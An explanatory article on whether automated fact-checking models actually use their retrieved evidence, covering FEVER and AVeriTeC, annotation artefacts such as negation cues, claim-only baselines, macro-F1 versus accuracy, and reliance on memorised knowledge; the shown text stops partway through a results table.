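# Do Fact-Checking Models Use Their Evidence? Testing Reliance on Sources and Finding Shortcuts in Benchmarks

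## What does it mean for a verdict to rest on its evidence?

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether documents support a claim. It has two stages, which *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes as evidence retrieval and claim verification. First, a retriever searches a collection, such as Wikipedia or the open web, for passages that bear on the claim. Then a verifier, today usually a large language model, reads the claim and the passages and returns a verdict. It often also cites some of the passages and adds a short explanation.

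*A Systematic Survey of Claim Verification* (Zerong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 198 studies and found a common four-step pipeline: fetch documents, select sentences from them, predict the verdict, and write a justification. Of the 156 papers that built or evaluated a system, 144 included verdict prediction and only 56 included justification writing. Most datasets use three verdict labels: supported, refuted, and not enough information.

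A careful person would work from the sources to the conclusion, but a verifier can return the right verdict without using the passages it received. The usual scores don't measure whether it used them.

### FEVER and AVeriTeC

Two datasets supply the claims for much of the research. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia. Annotators wrote short claims based on sentences from the introductions of popular pages, then negated some, swapped names in others, made claims broader or narrower, or only paraphrased them. In a separate round, annotators who did not know the original sentence gave each claim one of the three labels. For supported and refuted claims, they also marked the sentences that justified the label, which are called the gold evidence. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is only one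 source among many, so "refuted" means that Wikipedia contradicts the claim.

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVERITEC*, collected 4,568 real-life claims that journalists at 50 fact-checking organisations had already investigated. The evidence consists of questions and answers, and each answer comes from a web page that, as far as the annotators could tell, was online before the claim. A fourth label covers conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an example of it in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, a report on an open competition that used an enlarged version of the dataset. A US politician said that the country had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. According to the answers, gross emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472.3 million in 2017, then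 rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The claim is accurate about the fall between 2007 and 2017 but leaves out the rise in 2018.

### Four routes to "refuted"

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from FEVER. The claim is "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers," and the evidence is "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons." The correct verdict is "refuted", and a verifier can reach it in at least four ways.

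A verifier can refute the Magic Johnson claim in four ways. It can infer from the evidence that his thirteen seasons with the team rule the claim out. It can rely on the words "did not", which appear mostly in refuted claims because of how the annotators wrote them. It can use parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, which for a large model includes a good deal of basketball history. Or it can copy the ruling from a retrieved page on which a fact-checker has already judged the claim false. The fourth route is unlikely here because FEVER's evidence comes only from Wikipedia, but it is a problem elsewhere. The organisers of the AVeriTeC competition found fact-checkers' own articles among the documents they had given to competitors.

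All four verifiers earn the same point for accuracy, but their answers differ when the passage changes. Schuster, Shah and colleagues wrote a fictional replacement that supports the claim: "He played for the Giants and no other team." A verifier that uses its evidence should switch to "supported", while one that relies on the words "did not" or on stored knowledge about Johnson will still answer "refuted".

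### Correctness, sufficiency, support and reliance

Correctness, sufficiency, support and reliance are separate properties. A verdict is correct if it matches the annotators' label. The evidence is sufficient if a careful reader could settle the claim from the retrieved passages alone. The cited text provides support if, read on its own, it backs the statement or verdict it is cited for. The model relies on the evidence if different evidence would have changed its verdict.

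Evidence is sufficient only if it establishes the verdict on its own, so FEVER's annotators had to ask what they would conclude from the selected sentences alone. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a sentence that describes her as a Colombian singer. The guidelines asked for "not enough information" because a person can hold two citizenships, although many people would call the sentence a refutation. AVeriTeC tests sufficiency with a blind check, in which a new annotator sees only the claim with its questions and answers and gives a verdict. If this differs from the first annotator's verdict, the evidence goes back for another round. Even so, people disagree about what a set of sentences establishes. When two of the survey's authors relabelled 50 health claims from their marked evidence, they agreed with each other on 38.

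With a little invention, the Magic Johnson claim shows that each property can hold without the other three.

| What the verifier receives and does | Correct verdict | Sufficient evidence | Support | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the "13 seasons" sentence, reads it, answers "refuted" and cites it | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Receives the same sentence, answers "refuted" because of "did not", and cites the sentence | yes | yes | yes | no |
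| Receives only a sentence about Johnson's birthplace, answers "refuted" because of "did not", and cites the birthplace | yes | no | no | no |
| Receives both sentences, answers "supported" as it would for any passage, and cites the birthplace | no | yes | no | no |
| Receives only a sentence about his position, answers "supported" as it would for any passage, and adds "Johnson was a point guard" with a correct citation | no | no | yes | no |
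| Receives only the birthplace, concludes that he never left Michigan, answers "supported" and cites it, but would have answered "refuted" given the "13 seasons" sentence | no | no | no | yes |

Some of these rows resemble published results. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos asked ChatGPT about a claim that a cup of dandelion greens contains 535% of the recommended daily vitamin K. ChatGPT correctly answered "supported", but cited a nonexistent statement from the US Department of Agriculture. The annotators needed several questions and a calculation to reach the same verdict.

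The opposite failure, a wrong verdict despite sufficient evidence, is also common. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the gold evidence through each step of a fact-checking system. In a setting where the evidence was easy to find, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims, and for 33 of them the complete evidence had reached the verifier. In 15 of the 33, the verifier itself answered "not enough information". In the other 18, it gave a definite verdict that a set of automatic checks then overturned. One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The verifier received the sentence that contradicts this and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The checks found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to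 "not enough information".

The second row of the table is the hardest to detect, because the output is word for word the same as in the first. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. Nobody can tell from the answer and citation alone whether the model took the answer from the document or already knew it and looked for a document to match, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation.

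A verdict copied from a published ruling passes all four tests. The verdict is correct, the page is sufficient and supports it, and the verdict would have changed if the ruling had gone the other way. Copying is still a shortcut, because no such page exists for a claim that nobody has checked yet. So reliance is not enough, and one also has to ask what the model relies on.

### What "faithfulness" means in different papers

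Researchers often discuss these matters under the word "faithfulness", but they do not agree on its meaning. Wallat and colleagues note that earlier work used it to mean that a document supports a statement. They call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) follows their definition, so it can describe a citation as correct but unfaithful. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) cites, in a single paragraph, both work on whether retrieved text supports an answer and work on whether a written rationale reflects how the model decided.

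*RFEval* (2026) finds no consensus definition and uses the word for yet another property, that the reasoning a model writes out is consistent and determines its final answer. A model could pass that test even if its reasoning ignored every document it received.

The loosest definition of faithfulness requires only that an answer not contradict the supplied passages. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which compares ways to find medical texts for a language model, used evaluation software that applied this definition. The retrieval methods scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while a model with no passages scored 0.978 because there was nothing for it to contradict. The paper rightly treats the 0.978 as an artefact of the measurement, but it shows that a high faithfulness score can mean little unless the reader knows how faithfulness was defined.

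### Accuracy, macro-F1 and guessing

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, and it should be judged against what guessing would achieve. FEVER's test set has equal numbers of the three labels, so a random guess gets about 33%, and so does giving the same answer every time. AVeriTeC's labels are uneven because journalists mostly pick dubious claims to investigate. In its original test set, 62.0% of the claims are refuted, 25.5% are supported, 6.3% have conflicting evidence and 6.2% have too little evidence. Random guessing among these four labels gets 25%, while always answering "refuted" gets 62%.

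Macro-F1 corrects for this by scoring each label separately and averaging the scores. The F1 score for a label is twice the number of times the verifier used it correctly, divided by the sum of the number of claims that carry the label and the number of times the verifier used it. We can compare the constant answer "refuted" with an invented verifier that tries to tell the labels apart, using 100 claims in roughly AVeriTeC's proportions.

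| Label | Claims | F1 of always "refuted" | Second verifier: times used | Second verifier: correct | Second verifier: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 62 | 0.77 | 50 | 38 | 0.68 |
| Supported | 26 | 0 | 28 | 16 | 0.59 |
| Conflicting | 6 | 0 | 11 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Not enough information | 6 | 0 | 11 | 3 | 0.35 |

The constant answer has higher accuracy, 62% to 60%, but lower macro-F1, 19% to 49%. Its macro-F1 of 19% is no better than random guessing, which would score about 20%.

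Plain accuracy also largely hid that one real system was doing something useful. Pavlíček and colleagues tested the system on a sample of AVeriTeC claims, where it scored 65.0%, only three points more than always answering "refuted" would get on the original test set. Its balanced accuracy, the average share of correct verdicts per label, was 57.6%, while a constant answer would get 25% on four labels.

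Macro-F1 reveals when a verifier relies on the most common label, but it does not detect the four routes. A verifier that uses only the wording of the claim can do well on several labels and get a respectable macro-F1 without using any documents. Some benchmarks give credit only when the system has also retrieved the right evidence. This tests the retriever, but the verifier may still have ignored the evidence.

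### When reliance matters

How a model reached its verdict matters when nobody checks that verdict against the source. People trust unchecked verdicts because of the system's record. If the model built that record by remembering answers or relying on telltale phrases, the record is a poor guide to how it will do on claims where neither is available. When somebody has confirmed that a single verdict is right and that the citation supports it, how the model got there probably matters little.

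New events are the obvious case, because a model cannot remember what happened after its training ended. He and colleagues point out that fact-checking systems are mainly meant for emerging events, about which there is little public evidence. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, built a benchmark that gains new claims every quarter. They rated claims on a scale from −1 to +1 and measured the squared error of models working without web search. On average, the error rose from roughly 0.6 for claims from before a model's training data ended to above 0.8 for later ones. They also tested models on claims from the first quarter of 2026, which were too recent to be in any model's training data. With the ratings grouped into three bands, web search raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 62.2% to 89.6%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's only from 81.1% to 82.9%. Access to evidence clearly changed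 many of Claude's verdicts. Gemini's small gain does not show how many of its verdicts changed, because total accuracy can stay level while individual verdicts change in both directions.

Facts also change. Schuster, Shah and colleagues mention the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was correct until she won in July 2019. A system that reads her Wikipedia page should change its verdict as soon as an editor updates the page. A system that relies on what it remembers of her earlier career will still accept the claim after the final. A system that rejects claims containing "failed to" will be wrong until she wins, but a test written that August would score it above the one relying on memory. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, argue that verifiers should be judged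 by how well they adjust to new evidence. They add that existing datasets mark the relevant sentences but "do not enforce the model's verdict to rely on them".

Citations let readers check an answer, but few readers seem to do so. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students put questions to nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of the answers. For every chatbot, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references, yet they were still mostly very satisfied. Twelve students is a tiny sample, but *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) similarly reports that participants checked citations in just under 10% of cases. Some answers in that experiment carried random citations, and when participants checked these, they trusted the answer no more than one with no citations.

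So checking does seem to protect people against a source that has nothing to do with the answer, but it cannot protect them against the case in the second row of the table. A reader who opens the page on Magic Johnson will find that it confirms the thirteen seasons, but cannot tell whether the model's answer depended on it.

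## How can a claim give away its own verdict?

The words "did not" help to predict the verdict on the Magic Johnson claim because of how FEVER's annotators wrote false claims. They started from Wikipedia sentences, which are usually true and usually about something that happened. Rewording such a sentence or making it more general produces a supported claim. To get a refuted claim, the annotator has to change the meaning, and the quickest way is to negate the sentence, so that "played for the Lakers" becomes "did not play for the Lakers". Writing a negated claim that Wikipedia supports takes more thought, because the annotator has to find something that Johnson never did. Few annotators did so, and negation appears mostly in refuted claims. A model trained on these claims can learn to associate negation with refutation without receiving any evidence.

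Thorne and colleagues noticed the problem while they were building FEVER. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not". The team gave them more examples and, to discourage "not", redesigned the interface to highlight altered claims that contained it. This seems to have worked only in part. "Did not" is still the strongest cue for "refuted" in the finished dataset, and many of the other cues negate a sentence without "not", such as "yet to", "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to". Annotators may have turned to these phrases because of the highlighting, although the counts alone can't confirm that. The habit also produced claims that hardly anyone would make in real life, like the one about Labor Day being incapable of honouring workers.

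### The same fault in natural language inference

Researchers had already found this problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. A verifier's task is much the same, with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis.

For the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of the test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The researchers called the patterns behind this result "annotation artefacts".

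Many of the patterns reflected the writers' habits. "Nobody", "never" and "nothing" were typical of hypotheses that contradicted their captions. So were "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photo, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may have caused some of the habits. Their example caption was about two dogs running through a field, and the hypothesis that followed from it was "There are animals outdoors." "Animal" and "outdoors" then became typical of hypotheses that follow from their captions. Even the words most strongly associated with a label were not very frequent, so the 67% came from many small habits.

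Gururangan and colleagues explain that an artefact is a fault in the sample as a whole, which has too many contradictions of one kind. It doesn't make any single example wrong. For instance, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" does contradict a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. The gains over the most common label were largest, in relative terms, on the two datasets with hypotheses written by people. On SNLI, one of those two, the model got 69.0%, about double the 34.3% for the most common label. On four of the other eight datasets it gained nothing. This pattern fits the explanation that writers leave the cues, but human writing isn't the only cause. On a dataset with hypotheses that software generated from templates, the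 model got 86.6%, against 65.4% for the most common label.

### Finding the phrases that predict a label

To find such phrases in FEVER, Schuster and colleagues looked at bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring words. The obvious measure is p(l|w), the share of a bigram's occurrences that are in claims with label l. But this measure favours rare bigrams. A bigram that occurs twice, both times in refuted claims, gets a perfect score of 1 even though it could hardly help a model. Schuster and colleagues therefore used local mutual information (LMI):

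LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l|w) / p(l) )

Here w is the bigram, p(w, l) is the share of all bigram occurrences in the dataset that are w in a claim with label l, and p(l) is the overall share of label l. The logarithm measures how far the bigram raises the chance of the label above p(l). It is zero if the bigram makes no difference and negative if it makes the label less likely. Multiplying by p(w, l) gives more weight to bigrams that occur often.

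Suppose a dataset has 100,000 bigram occurrences, of which 20,000 are in refuted claims, so p(l) is 0.2. All the counts in this example are invented, and the logarithm is natural.

| Bigram | Occurrences | In refuted claims | Share refuted | Logarithm | LMI (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 | 5,545 |
| to be | 400 | 200 | 0.50 | log(0.5/0.2) = 0.916 | 1,833 |
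| never yodelled | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | log(1/0.2) = 1.609 | 32 |
| in the | 3,000 | 600 | 0.20 | log(0.2/0.2) = 0 | 0 |

For "did not", p(w, l) is 400/100,000, or 0.004, so its LMI is 0.004 × 1.386, or about 0.005545. "Never yodelled" has the largest logarithm but a tiny LMI because it occurs only twice. "In the" is the most common bigram, but its LMI is zero because it is no more frequent in refuted claims than expected.

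These are seven of the ten bigrams that Schuster and colleagues ranked highest for "refuted" in FEVER's training claims:

| Bigram | LMI in training claims (millionths) | Share refuted, training claims | Share refuted, development claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| yet to | 721 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| does not | 680 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| refused to | 638 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| failed to | 613 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
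| only ever | 526 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| to be | 438 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Only about 20% of the training claims are refuted, so "did not" raises the chance of that label roughly fourfold. Learning these cues improves a model's score only if they also work in the development set, a separate set of claims used for testing. Most of the shares are even higher there, partly because a third of the claims are refuted.

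Some cues don't carry over from the training claims to the development set. Three of the ten strongest training bigrams for "not enough information", "Wyatt Earp", "Will Ferrell" and "Tim Rice", do not occur there. Thorne and colleagues had assigned each Wikipedia page they used to write claims to only one part of the dataset. This removes many cues that depend on a particular person, but not the annotators' habits of phrasing, which are the same in every part.

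Supported claims also have cues, though weaker ones. Claims containing "least one" (from "at least one") or "person who" were supported 90% of the time in the training set, but 77% and 61% of the time, respectively, in the development set. These phrases probably come from the instruction to make some claims more general, since a sentence about a particular film easily yields the claim that somebody acted in at least one film. Schuster and colleagues estimate that about 34% of refuted claims in the development set contain one of the 1,000 strongest bigrams for their label, compared with 33% of supported claims and 16% of "not enough information" claims.

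Besides containing a negation, a refuted claim may give away its verdict by being implausible, a cue that a list of bigrams would miss. In *FAVIQ*, Park, Min and colleagues (2022) read a small random sample of 30 refuted claims from FEVER. Nine contained a negation, and four used an antonym, such as the claim that the Athletics lost the 1989 World Series, which they won. For six others, including "Mutiny on the Bounty is Dutch", they could find no reason why anyone would believe the claim.

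### Wording or world knowledge?

Schuster and colleagues trained BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text including Wikipedia, to predict FEVER's verdicts from the claims alone. It got 61.7% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 69.7% for a leading system that used evidence.

BERT might have reached this score by using facts learned in earlier training rather than by relying on telltale phrases. To separate the two explanations, Schuster and colleagues used an older neural network, InferSent, which turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, before it processes the sentence. They trained one version with existing GloVe vectors, which were computed from a huge collection of web text and contain some information about the world. For example, the vector for a city may be close to the vector for its country. They gave the other version random vectors, so it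 could learn only from FEVER's claims and labels.

The version with GloVe vectors scored 57.3%, which is 24.0 points above guessing. The version with random numbers scored 54.1%, which keeps 20.8 of those points. Schuster and colleagues concluded that world knowledge is not the main reason a model can do well from the claim alone.

This is convincing for InferSent. World knowledge may account for only part of the 3.2 points, since GloVe vectors also help the model recognize words with similar meanings, such as "failed" and "refused". But the experiment can't explain why BERT scored another 4.4 points higher. BERT may have used facts it learned from Wikipedia, or it may just have been better at detecting patterns of wording. The result also doesn't apply to current language models, which contain far more world knowledge than GloVe vectors.

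### Building a claim-only baseline

BERT and InferSent served here as claim-only baselines. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the general procedure. For fact-checking, researchers remove the evidence from every training and test example, train a model from scratch on the remaining claims and labels, and test it on claims without evidence. They must then compare its score with the scores from guessing and from always giving the most common label.

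Training a new model is essential because deleting the evidence from a finished verifier's input gives results that are hard to interpret. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) explains why. The verifier has never been trained on inputs without evidence, so if it gives the same verdict as before, it may have ignored the evidence all along, or it may just behave oddly when half of its input is missing.

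A baseline that only counts words can learn little except wording, while one built on a pretrained language model can also use facts from its pretraining. Claims that come from the same source should all go into the same part of the dataset, or the baseline may do well on test claims because it was trained on near-copies of them. Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) did this in *FEVEROUS*, a dataset of 87,026 claims to check against the text and tables of Wikipedia, by keeping together the three claims that annotators wrote from each passage or table.

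The next table gives accuracy in percent. Several of the results come from *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020). Thorne and Vlachos trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on claims alone and on claims paired with a second text. The two-label version of FEVER leaves out the label "not enough information". The guessing column gives the share of examples with the most common label.

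| Dataset | Source | Claim only | Guessing | Claim and second text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, three labels | Schuster and colleagues | 61.7 | 33.3 | – |
| FEVER, three labels | Thorne and Vlachos | 61.5 | 33.3 | 88.9 |
| FEVER, two labels | Thorne and Vlachos | 79.1 | 50 | 92.2 |
| FEVEROUS | Aly and colleagues | 58 | 56 | – |
| FaVIQ, ambiguous questions | Park and colleagues | 51.3 | 50 | 64.9 |
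| FaVIQ, ordinary questions | Park and colleagues | 59.4 | 50 | 74.6 |
| MultiFC | Thorne and Vlachos | 46.0 | not given | 44.8 |
| Liar-Plus, all labels | Thorne and Vlachos | 28.7 | not given | 20.5 |
| Liar-Plus, true or false | Thorne and Vlachos | 72.6 | not given | 70.5 |

FEVEROUS and FaVIQ have much lower claim-only scores than FEVER because their creators changed how claims were produced. For FEVEROUS, Aly and colleagues still asked people to write claims, and even to negate some of them. But annotators strongly preferred to write true claims, so for one claim in each set of three, Aly and colleagues decided in advance whether it should be true or false, with equal numbers of each. They also measured the association between words and verdicts throughout annotation and found no strong link. The claim-only baseline beat always guessing the most common label by only two points.

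Park and colleagues built claims from ambiguous questions that people had typed into Google, instead of using the usual writing task. One question asked when the first *Fast and Furious* film was created. The film came out in 2001, but filming took place in 2000. Pairing each meaning with its own date gives two true claims, and swapping the dates gives two false ones. The true and false claims therefore share nearly all their words, and a claim-only model does barely better than guessing. For ordinary questions, Park and colleagues used a question-answering model's mistakes as the false answers. The claim-only score then rises to 59.4%, perhaps because those mistakes have their own patterns.

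Park and colleagues also trained a claim-only model on FEVER and tested it on FaVIQ. It scored 79% on two-label FEVER but only about 51% to 52% on FaVIQ. What it had learned was almost useless outside FEVER, as one would expect if it had learned the habits of FEVER's annotators.

MultiFC and Liar-Plus contain real claims from fact-checking websites. On both, RoBERTa did slightly better without the second text, probably because that text wasn't proper evidence. The claim-only scores are hard to interpret because Thorne and Vlachos don't report the share of the most common label, which would be the right comparison. They say a model should get 33% if claims carry no information about their labels, but this holds only for three equally common labels. Liar-Plus has a finer scale of ratings, and its claim-only score of 28.7% is below 33%.

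### When accuracy and macro-F1 disagree

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested claim-only models on AVeriTeC and three scientific datasets. SciFact contains claims by experts about biomedical findings, ClimateCheck contains social-media posts about the climate, and ClimateFEVER contains real-world climate claims with evidence from Wikipedia. The claim-only model in this table is logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, applied to weighted word counts. The scores are macro-F1 in percent.

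| Dataset | Random guessing | Claim only | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 23.32 | 37.06 | 13.7 |
| SciFact | 33.17 | 39.63 | 6.5 |
| ClimateCheck | 32.78 | 59.45 | 26.7 |
| ClimateFEVER | 21.84 | 36.84 | 15.0 |

The gain on ClimateCheck is by far the largest, and the claim-only models there beat systems that received retrieved evidence. The gain on SciFact is weak evidence of a shortcut because it is only a little above the five points that Usmanova and colleagues attribute to label noise.

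On AVeriTeC, macro-F1 suggests that the words of a claim help predict its verdict, but accuracy does not. The claim-only model's macro-F1 was 37%, far above the roughly 19% for always answering "refuted". Its accuracy was 55.2%, below what that constant answer would get, since nearly 60% of the training claims are labeled "refuted".

Usmanova and colleagues trained the classifier to give rare labels more weight, so it answers "supported" or "not enough information" more often than a model that aims only for accuracy. Many of these answers are wrong, which lowers accuracy, but enough are right to show that the claims contain information about the label. Its F1 was 36% for supported claims, against 25% for random guessing, and 26% for "not enough information", against 13%.

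This also makes the FEVEROUS result a little less reassuring. Supported claims make up 56% of that dataset and "not enough information" claims only about 5%. Aly and colleagues used only accuracy to compare their baseline with always predicting the most common label. A baseline could get 58% and still pick up useful cues for the rarer labels, so its macro-F1 would be useful too.

### What a high claim-only score proves

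If a claim-only model clearly beats guessing, the claims contain a shortcut, but this doesn't show that any particular verifier uses it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies language models that diagnose the mistakes of AI agents, makes the same point: a successful baseline of this kind "shows that a cue exists, not that models use it". The baseline could learn only from the claim, while the verifier also had the evidence.

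Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The drop suggests some reliance, but hard examples may be harder for other reasons. A model that used only the cues in the hypothesis would do badly on the hard examples, where those cues mostly point to the wrong label, so a score of 72.7% means that the model used the premise a good deal.

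Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They chose SNLI examples that a simpler model could already label correctly, most of them probably because of cues in the hypothesis, and rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed. The hypothesis stayed the same, so any cue in it still pointed to the old label. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally had a premise that placed the girl in a lush green field. In the new premise she crosses the Sahara on the ox, so the hypothesis now follows.

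A RoBERTa model trained on the ordinary SNLI data, including its artefacts, got between 76% and 90% of these edited examples right for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% for the change from "neither" to "follows". It averaged about 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. So the model used the premise most of the time, but the paper's title overstates this. In some of the failures Srikanth and Rudinger examined, the model stayed confident in the old label, which they attribute to artefacts.

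Elazar and colleagues ran a broader test on ten datasets covering four tasks. They replaced part of each input with the corresponding part of another example chosen at random. Whether models relied on the remaining part depended mainly on the dataset. A high claim-only score is therefore a good reason to test whether a verifier uses its evidence, but that test has to change the evidence.

On FEVER, Thorne and Vlachos's RoBERTa got 88.9% of claims right with the evidence and 61.5% without it. The evidence therefore made a difference on at least 27% of the claims, which the full model got right and the claim-only model got wrong. On the claims that both models got right, the full model may have used the evidence, the claim's wording, or both.

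### What a low score leaves open

A claim-only baseline can only find cues in the claim. To show how much it can miss, Feng and colleagues made an artificial version of SNLI. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis so that the pair reveals the label. If the premise has code word A, then B in the hypothesis means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, F means that it contradicts the premise, and D means neither. With a different code word in the premise, the same three words mean different labels. Neither code word reveals the label alone, so a model needs both the premise and the hypothesis to use the code. It can then label every example correctly without understanding English.

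They then found a milder version of this in the real SNLI data. A hypothesis-only BERT model got 70.1%. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, correcting 15% of the first model's errors. In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the last noun of the premise was "camera". With this noun added, the model correctly answered "contradiction", probably because the training data has many captions in which a child smiles at the camera.

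Word overlap between a premise and its hypothesis can also be a cue. In SNLI, 8.8% of the hypotheses that follow from their premise use only words from that premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model could learn to predict "follows" whenever all of a hypothesis's words appear in the premise, and a hypothesis-only baseline would not reveal this shortcut.

Fact-checking datasets allow similar shortcuts. FEVER has no annotated evidence for claims labelled "not enough information", so researchers have to supply some. Thorne and Vlachos used random sentences from the Wikipedia page that best matched the claim. These sentences often have little to do with the claim, while the gold evidence for the other labels is always relevant. A verifier could therefore use the evidence to recognise many of these claims by checking only whether it is on the same topic as the claim, without judging whether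 it is sufficient. This may explain some of the 27 points that RoBERTa gained from the evidence.

Aly and colleagues closed this gap in FEVEROUS by also collecting evidence for "not enough information" claims. They still found a slight link between the verdict and where the evidence appeared on the page. Evidence from the very top went with "supported" slightly more often than expected by chance, and evidence from far down went with "not enough information".

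A low score can also mean that the baseline was too weak. On FEVER, InferSent with random vectors got 54.1% and BERT got 61.7% from the same claims. If a word-counting classifier scores poorly on a new dataset, the dataset may still contain patterns that a better model would find.

### When is a cue legitimate?

The phrase "did not" is easy to call an artefact because annotators introduced it and it doesn't help predict verdicts on other datasets. Cues in claims made by real people are harder to classify. An absurd-sounding claim gives a sensible reader some reason to think it false.

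Thorne and Vlachos defend a distinction of this kind. They consider FEVER's bias more serious because it comes from mental shortcuts that annotators took when they invented claims. They argue that the biases in MultiFC and in the political claims behind Liar-Plus reflect real political viewpoints. Poliak and colleagues draw a similar line more cautiously. They say a model that labels a hypothesis without the premise may be justified if it uses knowledge about the world, though this is not in the spirit of the task. They find it less acceptable if the model uses statistical quirks of the data.

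Probability theory supports this up to a point. Suppose 80% of claims of a certain kind are false, so the odds are 4 to 1 against a new one. A verifier then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 20 to 4 in favour of the claim, a probability of about 83%. The evidence is strong enough to outweigh the prior, but the verifier is still right to use both, because ignoring the prior would waste information.

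The 80% comes from fact-checkers' archives, and it may be too high elsewhere because fact-checkers mostly choose dubious claims. Suppose that only 40% of such claims are false in the setting where people use the verifier, and that the evidence is weaker, only three times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. With the archive's 80% as its prior, the verifier puts the chance that the claim is false at 57% and answers "refuted", although the correct prior of 40% gives a chance of 18%. Political cues can cause the same error. A model may learn that fact-checkers often reject claims that mention a certain topic, and then reject a true claim about that topic when the evidence for it is thin.

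In FEVER, "refuted" means that Wikipedia contradicts the claim, so a claim isn't refuted just because it is implausible. If the retrieved passages don't address an absurd claim, the correct label is "not enough information". A verifier that labels the claim "refuted" because it seems implausible gives readers the impression that it found evidence when it didn't.

A cue in a real claim can be legitimate information about whether the claim is true and still be a shortcut in a test of whether a model uses evidence. A prior based on such cues is useful in a deployed system if it holds for the claims the system will check and if good evidence can override it. In a benchmark, it hardly matters whether the cue is an accident of annotation or reflects a fact about politics, because either way a model can score points without reading the evidence.

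Judging whether a claim is plausible takes knowledge, and current models have a great deal of it. Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the text of 63 AVeriTeC claims with no evidence, and it got 81.0% right. They had trained the word-counting classifier on the dataset's labels but not Claude, so the habits of one dataset's writers can't explain much of Claude's score. Most of it probably comes from knowledge the model already had.

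## Can a model reach the verdict from memory, or from evidence that already states it?

Claude's 81.0% on AVeriTeC claims could come from judging claims implausible, reasoning from general facts, or recalling the events and their outcomes. Its training data may even include the fact-checkers' articles about those very claims. A high claim-only score from a large language model therefore no longer shows that the dataset was carelessly written, since the events may simply be well known.

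Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, asked five open models to judge claims as supported or refuted, first from the claim alone and then with the gold evidence. These are the two largest models' accuracies, in percent. Each claim in the HOVER dataset draws on several Wikipedia articles.

| Dataset | Qwen3-32B, claim only | Qwen3-32B, gold evidence | Llama-3.1-70B, claim only | Llama-3.1-70B, gold evidence |
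|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER | 64 | 65 | 58 | 63 |
| FEVEROUS | 64 | 82 | 62 | 82 |
| ClimateFEVER | 82 | 85 | 83 | 84 |

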